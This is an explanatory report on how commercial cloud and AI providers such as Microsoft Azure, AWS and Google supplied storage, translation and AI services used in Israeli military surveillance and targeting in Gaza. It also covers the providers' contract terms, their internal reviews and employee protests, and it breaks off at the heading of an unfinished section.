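# Commercial Cloud and AI Providers in Military Targeting

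## What did the companies supply, and how was it used in targeting?

Cloud providers rent out computing power, storage and software hosted in their own data centres. The largest are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, all run by American companies. Most of their customers are civilian, but armed forces also rent these services, and some have used them to store, translate and search the intelligence they use to decide whom and what to attack. The providers also sell access to AI models. Azure customers, for example, can use the language models of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

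Most of the public evidence concerns Israel. On 7 October 2023 Hamas attacked Israel, killing about 1,200 people and taking more than 250 hostages. In the wars in Gaza and Lebanon that followed, the Israeli military bought far more from American technology companies than it had before. Some of the companies' employees have protested that their work helps to kill civilians. Microsoft says it found no evidence of such harm, and Amazon says it cannot see what its customers do. Since Iran struck Amazon data centres in March 2026, lawyers have also had an actual case in which to consider whether such buildings are lawful targets. Much in these disputes depends on what the companies supplied and how directly it contributed to decisions to strike.

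### Why an army rents servers

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) had its own internal cloud before the war. Col. Racheli Dembinsky commands Mamram, the unit that processes data for the whole military. At a conference near Tel Aviv in July 2024, she called this cloud a "weapons platform". It held applications for marking bombing targets, live video from drones, and command and fire control systems. The Israeli news outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call obtained a recording of her talk and built an investigation around it, which Responsible Statecraft also published as *IDF using Amazon cloud to store intel on 'everyone' in Gaza*.

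Dembinsky said that when the ground invasion of Gaza began in late October 2023, so many soldiers joined the army's internal system that it overloaded. The army switched on every spare server in its warehouses and set up another data centre, but still ran short. Dembinsky said it then went "outside, to the civilian world". A security source told the reporters that one intelligence system, the basis for many attacks in Gaza, suddenly had thirty times as many users and crashed. "You pay a million dollars, and you have a thousand more servers," the source said. Renting adds capacity quickly because the customer changes an order instead of waiting for hardware.

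Storage had been a problem for longer. Recorded speech takes up far more room than text, and the army used to delete old material to make room for new. Col. Avi Dadon, who ran the Defence Ministry's purchasing until 2023, told the same reporters that a military looking for a person to kill loses useful information when it deletes what looks unnecessary. Analysts collect billions of details that seem uninteresting, he said, and some of them become useful only later, when the person surfaces and there are five minutes to act.

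Dembinsky called the companies' AI services the "most important" advantage, ahead of storage. An intelligence source recalled his superiors reasoning that an army unit had no need to develop its own speech-to-text software because the cloud companies already had good tools.

Israel did much of its buying through Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract signed in 2021 under which Google and Amazon supply cloud services to the government, including the military. Microsoft bid for Nimbus and lost, but continued selling to the Defence Ministry. Microsoft sells what it calls "disconnected containers", packages of its AI tools that customers run on their own servers without an internet connection, so commercial software can operate inside a closed military network.

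### From a phone call to a target

Targeting is the process by which a military finds, identifies, approves and attacks a person or object. Nobody has published a history of one phone call that led to a strike, but officers have described the separate stages, and their accounts are consistent enough to trace a typical call through the process.

Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence unit, intercepts and records Palestinians' phone calls. The cloud provider stores the recordings, but none of the reporting describes a provider taking part in the interception. In earlier years the unit used its own servers to store the calls of tens of thousands of Palestinians it had classed as suspects. With Azure it could store the calls of millions, according to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, published in August 2025 with Local Call and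 the Guardian. The archive can now include calls in which neither speaker was a suspect at the time.

Software then transcribes the Arabic speech and translates it. *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), an Associated Press report, is the main account of this stage. An Israeli intelligence officer who works with the systems told the reporters that the military uses Azure to compile, transcribe and translate what it gathers through mass surveillance, including calls, texts and audio messages. He also relies on Azure for searching, since it can find a conversation between two people in a 50-page document, or passages in which people give each other directions.

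Analysts can then check the directions from the call against the military's own AI systems, rather than commercial ones, to pinpoint a location. Two of these systems are well known. Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), in service since early 2021, sorts through intelligence and suggests targets for strikes. Lavender scores people from 0 to 100 on how likely they are to be militants. An officer who used it told the Associated Press that the score draws on family ties and intercepted calls, among other things, so what is said in a call can affect a person's score as well as help pinpoint a location. The military developed both systems, but the Responsible Statecraft article could not establish whether civilian companies helped with Lavender.

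An intelligence analyst then vets each of Gospel's recommendations, and a senior officer adds those that pass to the "target bank", the military's store of possible targets, according to the NZ Herald. The military says that its analysts, together with high-ranking officers, examine targets independently and weigh the military advantage against the harm to civilians. It also says that an Arabic-speaking officer must review any translated call that it uses to identify a target. A soldier who worked with the targeting systems said that someone must confirm who is inside a house before an attack on it. The strike itself goes through the internal command systems, which the military insists it never moved to a public cloud.

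Outsiders cannot easily judge how thoroughly people review the targets. Tal Mimran, who served for ten years as a reserve legal officer in the Israeli military, told the Associated Press that a team of up to 20 people once needed a day or more to review and approve one airstrike, and that the military now approves hundreds a week. In a commentary on Habsora, analysts at RUSI, a British defence research institute, doubted that machines produce the targets at all. They thought it much more likely that software finds patterns in the data and humans do the rest, since commanders would want several people to cross-check a target before a strike. That checking would take up some of the time saved. If Mimran's figures are right, either many more people now check targets or each target gets less of their attention, but no published figure shows which.

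### Where errors enter

The commercial services are used mostly early in the targeting process, where a mistake can affect later steps. One intelligence officer told the Associated Press that he had seen targeting mistakes that relied on wrong machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew. In the only example he described in detail, the error was caught. The Arabic word for the grip on the launch tube of a rocket-propelled grenade is also the word for "payment". The software chose the wrong meaning, and the person verifying the translation did not notice at first, which could have put people who were talking about payments on target lists. The officer caught the mistake because he happened to be there. In his published remarks, he did not say whose translation software it was.

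Transcription carries a different risk. OpenAI has acknowledged that Whisper, its model for transcribing and translating speech, can make up text, including violent rhetoric. An invented violent sentence would be one of the worst errors in a transcript that analysts search for threats. The military could have bought Whisper, but neither the documents nor the officers name it as part of the Israeli system, and nobody has traced a strike to invented text.

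Other mistakes had little to do with language models. The officer described a spreadsheet titled "finals" in Arabic, which the system had attached to several people's profiles as the only incriminating evidence. It was an exam list naming at least 1,000 students from one area of Gaza. Another soldier gave the example of a house that AI flags because its owner has links to Hamas, although the owner lives elsewhere. A profile also shows at a glance who called whom and when, while listening to the original audio takes an extra step. The first officer worried that colleagues younger than 20, under pressure to find targets quickly, would jump to conclusions. Mimran was concerned about confirmation bias, because some reviewers may be lazy and others may be afraid to contradict the machine and turn out wrong.

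Particular deaths are harder to link to a particular tool. In November 2023 an Israeli airstrike in southern Lebanon hit Hoda Hijazi's car and killed her mother and her three daughters, aged 10, 12 and 14. A source with knowledge of the strike confirmed to the Associated Press that it was a mistake. An intelligence officer said that AI has helped pinpoint all targets in recent years and that in this case it had probably identified a residence, which the car then left; the error could have happened at any stage, from old, faulty information to the choice of the wrong vehicle. The military denied using AI during the strike itself and would not say whether AI had helped select the target. Nothing published connects a commercial service to those deaths.

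### How much the military bought

The purchases are better documented than how they were used. The Associated Press reviewed internal company data and documents and interviewed six current and former members of the Israeli army, three of them reserve intelligence officers, and 14 current and former employees of Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Most spoke anonymously. A few weeks earlier, +972 Magazine's *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft*, again published with Local Call and the Guardian, was based on a separate set of leaked records from Israel's Defence Ministry and Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary.

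| What the figure measures | Change | Compared with | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of Microsoft and OpenAI AI, March 2024 | nearly 200 times higher | before the week leading up to 7 October 2023 | Associated Press |
| Monthly use of Azure AI services, March 2024 | 64 times higher | the month before the war | +972 Magazine |
| Use of OpenAI's GPT-4 since October 2023 | 20 times higher | the pre-war period | +972 Magazine |
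| Azure storage use, monthly average over the first six months of war | 60% higher | the four months before the war | +972 Magazine |
| Data on Microsoft servers, July 2024 | doubled, to more than 13.6 petabytes | an earlier level | Associated Press |

The first two rows cover the same month but differ by a factor of three. They use different baselines, and perhaps different definitions of an AI service, so neither should be read as a correction of the other. Multiples this large also reflect a small starting point. The army began buying GPT-4 only in August 2023, so its "pre-war period" is about two months long. Storage, which the military already used heavily, grew by a much smaller multiple, though 13.6 petabytes is still roughly 350 times the space needed to hold every book in the Library of Congress.

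These figures measure only how much the military used the services. A translated page costs the same whether it contains a militant's phone call or a supplier's invoice, and a 200-fold rise in AI use does not mean 200 times as many targets or strikes. The buyers included the air force's Ofek Unit, which manages the databases of potential targets, but also the Military Advocate General's Corps, whose work is prosecution. About a third of the purchases were for "air-gapped" systems, which have no connection to the internet or other public networks. +972 Magazine took this as a sign of combat or intelligence use, which is a reasonable inference, but the records do not confirm it. Two sources in Unit 8200 confirmed that the Military Intelligence Directorate had bought Azure storage and AI services for gathering intelligence.

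The leaked records identify the AI services more specifically than the data reviewed by the Associated Press, which show heavy use of OpenAI models without naming any. In the leaked records, translation accounted for about half of average monthly use in the first year of the war and GPT-4 for about a quarter; the rest included a speech-to-text tool and a tool for analysing documents. Given how much translation the military used, it seems likely that some of the machine translation the officers described ran on Azure, although no document links a particular error to Azure. Neither set of records shows what the military asked GPT-4 to do.

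OpenAI responded to both investigations by saying that it has no partnership with the Israeli military. That does not contradict the findings, because the military bought the models through Azure and needed no agreement with OpenAI.

Microsoft sold engineering support as well as software. The Defence Ministry spent $10 million on 19,000 hours of it between October 2023 and June 2024. An intelligence officer who had worked with Azure staff on a surveillance system before the war described them to +972 Magazine as "people who are already working with the unit". About two weeks after the Hamas attack, Unit 8200's base sent a support request asking Microsoft to postpone planned maintenance for the rest of the year, because downtime could affect "life-saving systems". Microsoft declined to comment to the AP. According to Fortune, a May 2025 blog post appears to have been the company's first public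 acknowledgement of its part in the war.

The Israeli military would not answer detailed questions about commercial products either. It told the Associated Press that its AI tools in general "make more targets faster, but not at the expense of accuracy", and that they had often helped it to minimise civilian casualties. Its critics agree that the tools produce more targets faster. The military gave no error rates to support its claim about accuracy, and the anecdotes from officers, who mostly described mistakes they had caught, are too few to refute it.

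### What the stored intelligence was used for

Two clouds held the surveillance material. The evidence about one of them, AWS, comes mostly from interviews. According to three security sources in the Responsible Statecraft article, the Military Intelligence Directorate kept one of its data systems on Amazon's public cloud and had used it for mass surveillance in Gaza since at least the end of 2022. An officer described working with two screens, one connected to the army's private systems and the other to AWS, and making "orders from Amazon" for information.

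The same sources called the intelligence on AWS operationally "negligible" compared with what the internal systems held. But three people who took part in attacks said that in a number of cases it supplied "supplementary information" before airstrikes on suspected militants, some of which killed many civilians. It could also count against a strike. One source recalled using AWS to find out who was in a large building where a senior Hamas member was hiding among hundreds of refugees and sick people. The army called off the attack because it could not tell where in the building he was and feared for Israel's image. The military responded that it had not moved classified information or attack systems from its internal cloud to the public ones.

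Unit 8200's archive of calls on Azure looks considerably larger, and the evidence includes leaked Microsoft files. They record a meeting in late 2021 between Yossi Sariel, then head of the unit, and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, who called the partnership "critical" and promised resources for it. They also record the unit's intention to move up to 70 per cent of its data to Azure, including secret and top-secret material. The files suggest that by July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data. +972 Magazine converts this to about 200 million hours of audio, but that figure is not a count of recorded calls. The files also do not show how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200 rather than to the dozens of other units with Azure subscriptions.

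The documents mostly omit what the archive contained and what it was for, and the summaries of the 2021 meeting do not mention Palestinians. The rest comes from interviews with 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources. Several of them described the ambition to store "a million calls an hour". Three intelligence sources said that the unit had used the archive over the previous two years to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza, and that it often served as a basis for arrests in the West Bank. One officer said that when the army needs to arrest someone and lacks a good enough reason, the archive "is where they find the excuse". Others insisted that it had saved Israeli lives by exposing planned attacks. No source in the published account identifies a particular strike, so the link to targeting rests on the matching accounts of three unnamed people, which are consistent with the AP's account.

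Microsoft replied that its work with the unit was on cybersecurity, that Nadella attended the meeting for only ten minutes, and that it had never been aware of the surveillance of civilians or the collection of their calls on its services. In September 2025, after a further review, it cut off some services to a unit of the Defence Ministry. After publication, the Israeli military denied that Microsoft was helping it, or had ever helped it, to store or process data. That denial is difficult to reconcile with the sales records, which show dozens of army units buying those services.

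### Photographs and face recognition

On 16 November 2026 the Guardian reported, from leaked documents and interviews with military sources, that an army department known as Rolling Stone had also uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to an Amazon data centre near Tel Aviv. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*, the department told Amazon about the upload in early 2024 so that it could use Rekognition, Amazon's image-analysis software, for a face-recognition project. Soldiers had routinely photographed Palestinians at checkpoints after the Hamas attack, including people displaced by Israeli airstrikes. As ynet's *יוצרי הסרט נז"א* (2026) pointed out, the Guardian did not show the documents in its article, so outsiders cannot yet check its reading of them.

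The upload is well supported, but it is unclear whether the project ever became operational or where some of the images came from, according to *Israel Uploaded 3.5m Photos Of Palestinians To Amazon Face-Scanning Tool*, BriefTea's short digest of coverage in the Israeli newspaper Haaretz. Accounts also differ on how the military used the software in the first months of the war. The Jerusalem Post reports that the military used Rekognition to identify both hostages and people suspected of terrorism. Truzman (2026), who criticizes the Guardian's investigation in *What the Guardian Didn’t Explain About Amazon’s Facial Recognition Tool*, reads it more narrowly. He says the Guardian named Rekognition only in connection with the hostages and wrote of "facial recognition technology" in general when discussing suspects. His reading is safer to rely on because it is narrower and follows the Guardian's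 wording. No account links a Rekognition result to a strike.

Neither the military nor AWS disputed the upload in their replies to the press. The military declined to discuss any contract or service tied to its operations when The Jerusalem Post asked for a response. An AWS spokesperson told the Guardian that the company has no "visibility" into what customers run in its cloud, and denied that soldiers had worked from its Tel Aviv offices.

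Truzman, who writes for HonestReporting, a group that criticises media coverage of Israel, takes no position on whether the military should have used Rekognition. He complains that readers never learned how it works. Rekognition maps the features of two faces and returns a score for their similarity, and Amazon warns that even a score of 99 per cent does not guarantee a match. For public-safety uses, the company recommends a threshold of at least 99 per cent and a human reviewer. Truzman also points out that a different system, built by the Israeli company Corsight and used by military intelligence alongside Google Photos, wrongly flagged the civilians whom the Guardian mentioned, citing the New York Times. That leaves no reported misidentification by Rekognition in Gaza. His point about similarity scores helps the military only if its soldiers treated a high score as a lead to verify, and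 nobody has reported whether they did.

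## Can providers see or stop military use of their services?

The lack of "visibility" that AWS describes is normal for commercial cloud services. A provider knows who holds an account, which services the customer buys, how much data it stores and in which country, but does not ordinarily open the files. It can still learn about customers' work when they negotiate with its salespeople, ask its engineers for help or, as reportedly happened with the Rekognition photographs, tell it what they are uploading.

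Whether a provider can stop military use of its services depends largely on its contract. The company runs the servers, so it can switch off an account, but it may have promised not to. Google and Amazon reportedly made that promise to Israel. Microsoft did not, and in September 2025 it disabled some services an Israeli intelligence unit was using.

### What Google and Amazon agreed to

The $1.2 billion Nimbus contract of 2021 runs for an initial seven years. The Israeli Finance Ministry announced it as a service for "the government, the defense establishment and others". A government list names bodies that must buy any cloud services they need from Google and Amazon, including the Bank of Israel and the Israel Airports Authority, according to The Intercept's *Israeli Weapons Firms Required to Buy Cloud Services From Google and Amazon*. An office that prefers another supplier must ask two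 government committees for an exemption.

Google has repeatedly said that the ministries using Nimbus "agree to comply with our Terms of Service and Acceptable Use Policy". Its public cloud terms prohibit anything that "can cause death, serious harm, or injury". In December 2024, The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* cast doubt on whether those terms apply. According to a 63-page overview on the Israeli government's procurement website, Israel "adjusted" the two Nimbus providers' service agreements, and the adjusted versions are "the only terms that shall apply". The Finance Ministry called them confidential and would not release them, so outsiders cannot check how much of Google's ordinary policy still applies.

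In December 2020, before Google won the contract, Google lawyer Edward du Boulay warned executives in an email that the company would have to accept "a non negotiable contract on terms favourable to the government". He wrote that Israel could change the contract unilaterally and that Google would have almost no ability to sue for damages if Israel breached the rules on permitted uses.

More of the contract's terms became public in October 2025, when the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on Israeli Finance Ministry documents that the Guardian had obtained. The documents included a finalised version of the contract. According to their account, republished by the Indian news site The Wire, the contract forbids Google and Amazon to restrict Israel's use of their products, even when that use breaches the companies' own terms or when company policy changes. A company that cut off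 access would face legal action and heavy financial penalties. Israeli officials wanted the clause because they feared that a foreign court, or pressure from employees and shareholders, might lead the companies to withdraw. Google and Amazon reportedly beat Microsoft to the contract partly because they were willing to accept such conditions.

A Finance Ministry analysis of the deal mentions only three limits on Israel's use of the services: Israel may not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the companies' technology. The last two protect the companies' commercial interests, and Israel's own law governs everything else. If the analysis is accurate, Google would have no contractual ground to object to a military use that is legal in Israel but contrary to Google's public policy.

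Google declined to tell the reporters which of Israel's demands it had accepted. It said it had been "very clear" about the terms that govern Nimbus and that nothing had changed. That answer would be consistent with the documents if Google meant the adjusted terms. But when a spokesperson made the same point to Wired and Time in 2024, the statements linked to the public versions of the terms. In its published reply, Amazon did not address the ban on suspension.

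### The "wink" payments

A court can order a provider to hand over files that the provider itself does not read. Under the CLOUD Act, a US law of 2018, American law enforcement agencies can demand data from American cloud companies even when the servers are abroad, so keeping the data in Israel does not put it out of their reach. Such orders often forbid the company to tell its customer. Israeli officials foresaw that an investigator might seek their data in a case about abuses against Palestinians, and they wanted a warning. The contract calls the arrangement "special compensation". According to The Wire's text, it works like this:

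1. A foreign court or agency orders Google or Amazon to hand over Israeli data and forbids the company to disclose the order.
2. The company hands over the data.
3. Within 24 hours it pays the Israeli government a four-digit sum in shekels, made up of the foreign country's international dialling code followed by zeros. For the United States (+1) the payment is 1,000 shekels, and for Italy (+39) it is 3,900.
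4. If the company concludes that the order forbids even this hint about the country, it pays 100,000 shekels instead, or about $30,000.

Israel would learn of the disclosure only after it happened, so it could not block the transfer. It would know that someone abroad was looking at its data, and usually in which country.

Former US prosecutors told the Guardian that the arrangement was highly unusual and could breach a company's duty to keep a subpoena secret. Other experts called it a "clever" workaround that might comply with the letter of the law but not its spirit. The Israeli officials had themselves noted that their demands "might collide" with US law, in which case the companies would have to break either the contract or the law.

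Both companies deny evading their legal duties. Amazon said it has no processes "to circumvent our confidentiality obligations on lawfully binding orders", and Google called the idea that it would evade its obligations "categorically wrong". The Finance Ministry called any suggestion that Israel compels companies to break the law "baseless". Neither company would say whether it had ever sent such a payment, and the reporters did not identify one. The denials are about what the companies do, so they could be true even if both signed the clause, provided neither has acted on it unlawfully.

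### Google's account of the military work

Google also says that Nimbus is "not directed at" highly sensitive, classified or military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. The list of obligatory customers is hard to reconcile with that statement, because it includes two state-owned arms makers, Rafael Advanced Defense Systems and Israel Aerospace Industries. Rafael makes the Spike missile, and Israel Aerospace Industries makes the Heron drone, which often carries it. The Israeli military has used both companies' weapons widely in Gaza. Google repeated its statement when The Intercept asked how it was consistent with having such customers.

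The list does not show what the arms makers buy, or from which of the two providers. In June 2023 Rafael said it had begun moving some "unclassified" work to AWS. A missile maker needs payroll and email services like any other company, and buying those from Google would satisfy the requirement without Google's services being used for weapons. The list therefore makes Google's statement less reassuring but does not prove it false.

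The Intercept found that government bodies may move "vital systems of high sensitivity level" to the "digital marketplace", through which Nimbus users get other companies' software, and that no "permitted use" rules apply there. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, told employees in October 2024 that the contract was "not designed for" classified military information. That may be true, but the customer is free to use the service for purposes it was not designed for.

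A commander in the Israeli army's computing unit said that the technology companies' cloud and AI services had given Israel "very significant operational effectiveness" in Gaza. She was describing the companies' services in general, so her remark does not show how much of the benefit came through Nimbus. However, several Israeli security sources confirmed to the reporters that the army makes extensive use of Nimbus infrastructure, including the large data centres that Google and Amazon built in Israel.

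### Microsoft's two reviews

Microsoft has separate contracts with the Defence Ministry, under what it calls its standard terms. In May 2025, after months of press reports and employee complaints, the company announced the results of an internal review and of further fact-finding by an unnamed outside firm (Microsoft, 2025). The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. They found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to target or harm people in Gaza, and no evidence that the ministry had broken the terms of service.

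Microsoft also said in the statement that the reviews could not cover how customers use its software on their own servers, which would include its "disconnected containers", or the government cloud that Google and Amazon supply, because it cannot see either. It added that militaries typically use their own software, or software from defence contractors, for surveillance and operations, and that it had provided no such software. But the intelligence officers who described using Azure were using ordinary commercial tools for storage, translation and search, so a review that looked for specialised military software would have missed that use.

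Microsoft could scrutinise individual uses when it chose to. In the weeks after 7 October 2023, it gave the Israeli government emergency help beyond the normal contract to find hostages, approving some requests and refusing others. Ordinary Azure customers do not have to make such requests.

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that Unit 8200 was storing its archive of Palestinian phone calls on Azure. Nine days later Microsoft opened a formal review under the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from a consulting firm. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit of Israel's Defence Ministry. Smith wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the reviewers had found evidence for "elements" of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands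 and of AI services. The disabled subscriptions covered some cloud storage and some AI tools, while Microsoft's work on Israel's cybersecurity continued.

By then Unit 8200 had probably moved the archive. The Guardian's follow-up, published in the Irish Examiner as *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, put its size at up to 8,000 terabytes. Sources familiar with the transfer said the data left the Netherlands in early August, within days of the first article. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to put it on AWS. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the Guardian's questions, and nobody has confirmed that the data arrived there.

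Israeli military officials told local media that they had backed up the data in advance and that the cut-off did "no damage" to the army's operational capabilities. They had an obvious reason to say so, but the claim is plausible because Microsoft stopped providing the services about seven weeks after the Guardian's article, which was ample warning for a customer able to move thousands of terabytes. If the archive did go to AWS, it went to a provider that, unlike Microsoft, had reportedly signed away its power to suspend the unit.

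Yotam Berger, a legal scholar at Stanford, still regards the decision as important. In *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (2025), he argues that private companies now hold "kill switches" over state surveillance. Courts tend to defer to governments on security, and he doubts that a security service will restrain itself, so a provider may be the only effective outside check. He also sees two difficulties. A company that objects to surveillance on Azure has to decide whether it also objects to the same agency using Word or Excel. And if cut-offs become common, security agencies may stop relying on private providers, especially foreign ones. So far, Israel seems instead to have moved towards private providers that have promised not to cut it off.

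### What a review can find without reading the files

Neither Microsoft nor Covington opened the ministry's data. They relied on Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. Microsoft says it did not open the data in Azure because it promises customers privacy, but it does not say whether it was technically able to read the files. By contrast, Microsoft cannot see how customers use software on their own servers, because it does not hold that data.

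Business records can still show which unit paid for which services, when its storage grew and in which country, and what Microsoft's employees discussed with it. A large volume of storage, along with speech and translation tools, suggests that the unit is storing recorded conversations rather than office files, and an engineer may say so outright in an email. But the records cannot show whose calls the unit kept, or whether an analyst searched those calls before a strike.

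A provider can enforce a ban on mass surveillance more easily than a ban on harm. Storing a whole population's calls takes an enormous amount of space, which appears on the bill. An analyst who looks up one address before an airstrike uses almost nothing, and to the provider the search looks like any other. Microsoft based its cut-off on its rule against mass surveillance, and the evidence it announced in September neither supports nor contradicts intelligence sources' accounts of airstrikes.

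Microsoft could also investigate further without reading the ministry's files. According to its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the company gave the ministry an opportunity to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms. This puts the burden of proof on the customer, who knows what the files contain. The summary does not include the ministry's answer, if there was one.

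A review based on interviews depends on the candour of the people interviewed. The Institute for Human Rights and Business, a research organisation, argues in *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026) that the first review cleared Microsoft partly because "those who knew most told the least". Some of the Israel-based staff who worked with Unit 8200 had served in it, and the institute writes that senior executives later faced the possibility that these employees had concealed information. People familiar with the later inquiry said it also examined whether staff in Tel Aviv felt "conflicting loyalties" between the company and the army, according to Ynet's *Microsoft changes its human rights policy following review of IDF’s use*.

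Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources outside Microsoft "had information we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". Without those sources, Microsoft would have been left with its May conclusion, which the same kinds of records had supported.

### New controls and continuing services

Microsoft closed the review in June 2026 and said that Covington's factual findings had not changed since September. It announced five measures:

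- stricter checks before it signs contracts for national security work;
- a review of how it oversees employees' security clearances in some countries outside the United States;
- periodic reviews of its acceptable use and national security policies as circumstances change, for example when a conflict begins;
- more guidance for employees on what its policies forbid;
- a new channel, called Trusted Technology Review, through which employees can report concerns anonymously.

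None of these measures lets Microsoft see more of what a customer does in Azure. They are meant to improve what the company asks before a sale and what it hears from its own staff afterwards, which is where the first review seems to have failed. The review of clearances may be important because an employee with a foreign security clearance may know about a project but be unable to tell headquarters. Microsoft did not explain what it would change about clearances. It also did not commit to checking whether customers use its services in the way they described before signing.

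The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) criticised the summary for omitting the departures at Microsoft Israel. The subsidiary's chief and several managers had left by May, after an internal investigation into its work with the Defence Ministry, and Microsoft France temporarily took over its management. According to the Israeli business newspaper Globes, the investigators had asked whether the subsidiary was open enough with headquarters about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. In December 2025, shareholders had rejected a proposal that would have made the company assess how well its human rights checks work, The National reported.

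Microsoft still sells the ministry software, professional services, Azure cloud services and Azure AI, including translation, but this business may shrink. Globes reported in May that the ministry wanted to renew its Microsoft contract at the end of 2026 on a smaller scale, mainly for simpler products such as desktop software, and that defence units had already moved much of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google.

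### A provider's limits as a security risk

The US military has treated a provider's power to restrict use as a danger in itself. The AI company Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract, and its model Claude ran on classified networks. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to accept "any lawful use" of Claude because it read the phrase as permitting fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud*, 2026). No American company had received that label before. The government argued that Anthropic might "pull the plug" at any time (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). Anthropic told the court that it cannot manipulate Claude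 once the model is running in classified military networks, Newsday reported. In August a federal judge in California found the designation to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled 2-1 for the Pentagon in a separate case about a different rule (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The Pentagon can therefore continue to remove Claude and bar it from defence work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear that case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree.

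## Are the providers complicit, as protesting employees say?

Employees objected to these contracts years before any provider restricted one. In October 2021, six months after Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, workers at both companies condemned it in an open letter in the Guardian. Their campaign, No Tech for Apartheid, calls on the companies to drop the contract. A campaign at Microsoft, No Azure for Apartheid, calls on the company to end its work for the Israeli military. Both campaigns accuse the companies of complicity in genocide, which Israel denies committing.

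Complicity is responsibility for helping another party commit a wrong. In everyday use, the word can cover anyone who profits from doing business with a wrongdoer. Lawyers ask narrower questions about how much the help mattered and what the helper knew or wanted. A company can be complicit by one legal or ethical standard but not by another.

### Protests and dismissals

In April 2024 Google employees held sit-ins at company offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California. Google fired 28 people within days, and more soon afterwards. It said protesters had obstructed colleagues and kept them out of its premises. Dozens of the dismissed workers filed a complaint with the National Labor Relations Board, the US labour regulator, to get their jobs back. They alleged that Google had unfairly fired or suspended about 50 people, Claims Journal reported. The board does not appear to have ruled on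 the complaint.

Microsoft fired the organisers of a vigil for Palestinians at its headquarters in Redmond, Washington, in October 2024. The following spring, employees confronted the company's leaders at its 50th anniversary event, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Big tech companies allegedly complicit in war crimes*. Workers have disrupted Build, Microsoft's annual conference for software developers, three years in a row, according to The Arab Daily News' *NO AZURE FOR APARTHEID* (2026).

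The largest Microsoft protests came in August 2025, after the Guardian's report on Unit 8200. Current and former employees and local activists camped on the Redmond campus, paddled kayaks past executives' waterfront homes and held a sit-in at Brad Smith's office. Microsoft fired four workers who had taken part in protests, saying they had seriously breached its policies and that the demonstrations had created safety concerns. Some shareholders consider Microsoft's treatment of protesters retaliatory. Their paper *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (Investor Advocates for Social Justice, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the company sought the FBI's help in tracking protests and flagged internal emails containing words like "Gaza". The paper argues that such treatment may discourage staff from reporting abuses. This is a practical concern because Microsoft's first review depended on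 what its staff would tell it.

Sofia Liguori worked on making electricity grids more efficient at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. She now calls that job "building the nice face of the devil". *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) describes how she tried to change the company before she left. In August 2025, after returning from maternity leave, she wrote to her team about Nimbus and asked to discuss it at a meeting. A senior manager refused. She then posted news articles in internal channels, and says that the company deleted those containing the word "genocide" under a rule against "aggressive language".

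In April 2026 Liguori and more than 600 colleagues petitioned Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reject a classified AI contract with the Pentagon, but Google signed it. Liguori stopped work the day after the announcement, using up sick leave and holiday, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). She formally resigned on 20 October. Several other DeepMind workers have resigned over the company's military work, according to Democracy Now!'s *Meet AI Engineer Who Resigned from DeepMind* (2026).

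### What the protests changed

Liguori spoke to the press despite the lifetime non-disparagement agreement that Google employees sign. In early November 2026, after her case, a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the agreement against people who criticise Google after leaving. Google has not changed its position on Nimbus.

Microsoft went further by cutting off services, and the protesters claim some of the credit. Hossam Nasr, a former Microsoft engineer whom police arrested at two of the August 2025 protests, called the cut-off "validation that direct action works" in KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026). But the encampment cannot have prompted Microsoft's review, which the company announced on 15 August, four days before the encampment began. Smith told employees that the review concerned allegations in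 the Guardian's article. The encampment may still have made a second finding of "no evidence" harder to defend. The digital rights group EFF credits journalists, employees and outside organisations together, which seems about right.

Five years of protest at Google have not ended Nimbus. Reporters have not found a specific breach that Google admits, and the company reportedly promised Israel that it would not suspend the service. Microsoft had evidence of a breach and a contract that left it free to act. Without these, protest might have had no more effect on Microsoft than it has had on Google.

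### Three standards

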